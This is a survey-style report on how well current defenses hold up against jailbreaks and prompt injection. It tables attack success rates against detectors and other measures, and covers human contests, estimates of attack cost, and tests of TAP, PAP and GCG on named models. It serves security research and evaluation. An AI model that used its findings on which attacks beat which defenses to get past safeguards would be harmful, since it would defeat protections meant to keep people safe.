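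The other ten defenses target prompt injection. Success there means hijacking a task, so the rates don't carry over to jailbreaks. The table shows how often the search attack succeeded on 80 scenarios with two models, and how many ordinary tasks one of them still completed:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
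| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt-Guard detector | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard detector | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging harmless messages. Static tests had not revealed such failures. The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, the defense trained on injections from a fixed template, was 2% for prepared attacks and 96% for the search attack.

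Nasr and colleagues write that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on this model by 28 points, about twice the margin of error. They expect a larger budget would raise success rates on this model, but they did not test this.

They blame many of the failures on training with fixed attacks. Drawing on earlier work on image classifiers, they argue that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when developers optimize attacks inside the training loop, and only against those kinds of attack. R2D2 fits this view, since it resisted new suffixes but not PAIR or TAP. The view explains the failure of circuit breakers poorly, because their training uses harmful replies instead of a fixed set of attacks.

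### Whether an unlimited attacker is a fair test

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort that takes. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day is not secure in the way that good encryption is. A defender can reply that few security measures outside cryptography meet this standard. A lock that takes an hour to pick still stops most burglars, and a jailbreak that takes a week may deter most people who want one. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend detectors as limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

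In their own contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing prompt injections, and together they beat every challenge. But with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON coincided with a fall in the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. A defender would therefore call MELON broken if any success counts, but useful if the standard is the effort per success.

In the contest, people and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios. People together succeeded on all of them, and the search attack succeeded on 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search attack. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people, any one of whom could succeed, which makes a group hard to compare with a program.

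The best evidence that defenses increase the effort needed to jailbreak a model comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards.

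Protection also varies widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

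Such cost estimates depend on how one counts jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can mislead, because many may be minor variants of one another and an attacker needs only one. It therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single universal jailbreak. Its automated judge missed about a quarter of the successful attacks in a checked sample from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks, so they can't show how often the judge would miss one on a well-defended model.

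A defense that takes experts a lot of work to break protects less if one of them can share the result, or if a program can do the work instead. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Tests of current models

Recent tests rarely include gibberish suffixes, persuasion and human attackers together. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest for fluent attacks, with separate results for TAP and PAP on three Claude models. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

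| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, counting only prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, counting only prompts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | – |

Fixed templates and encodings almost never worked, even though some of them, such as role-play templates, are readable. Attacks that reworded each request succeeded much more often. On Fable 5.1, PAP succeeded nearly as often as TAP, even though PAP had only one try and no feedback.

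Resistance to one fluent attack, TAP, did not predict resistance to the other, PAP. Among prompts that got a reply, TAP's success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost equal, but PAP's differed more than fourfold. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while PAP's overall success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%.

That rise may not be entirely due to the target model, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped TAP as much as PAP, and that TAP's rates on the two Fable models were the same among prompts that got a reply. The table lists those rates as 9.7% and 12.1%, which weakens the argument, though PAP's rate changed far more. All the rates are probably too low, because the judges saw only replies that an earlier automatic check had flagged.

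*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG's gibberish suffixes succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna, 12.7% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Claude Sonnet 4. The rates on the closed models may be low both because the suffixes transfer poorly and because the models resist them. The requests and judges also differ from Franco's, so comparing the two sets of results can't establish whether Claude models resist suffixes better than persuasion.

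*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest recent human test, a public prompt injection contest. About 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still obtained 13 of 37 target behaviors at least once from Opus 4.5, and all 37 from Gemini. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same independent chance of success, and the attempts had been spread evenly over the behaviors, participants would have obtained about 30 of the 37. The successes clustered on the easier behaviors, so the average success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how well a model resists any particular one.
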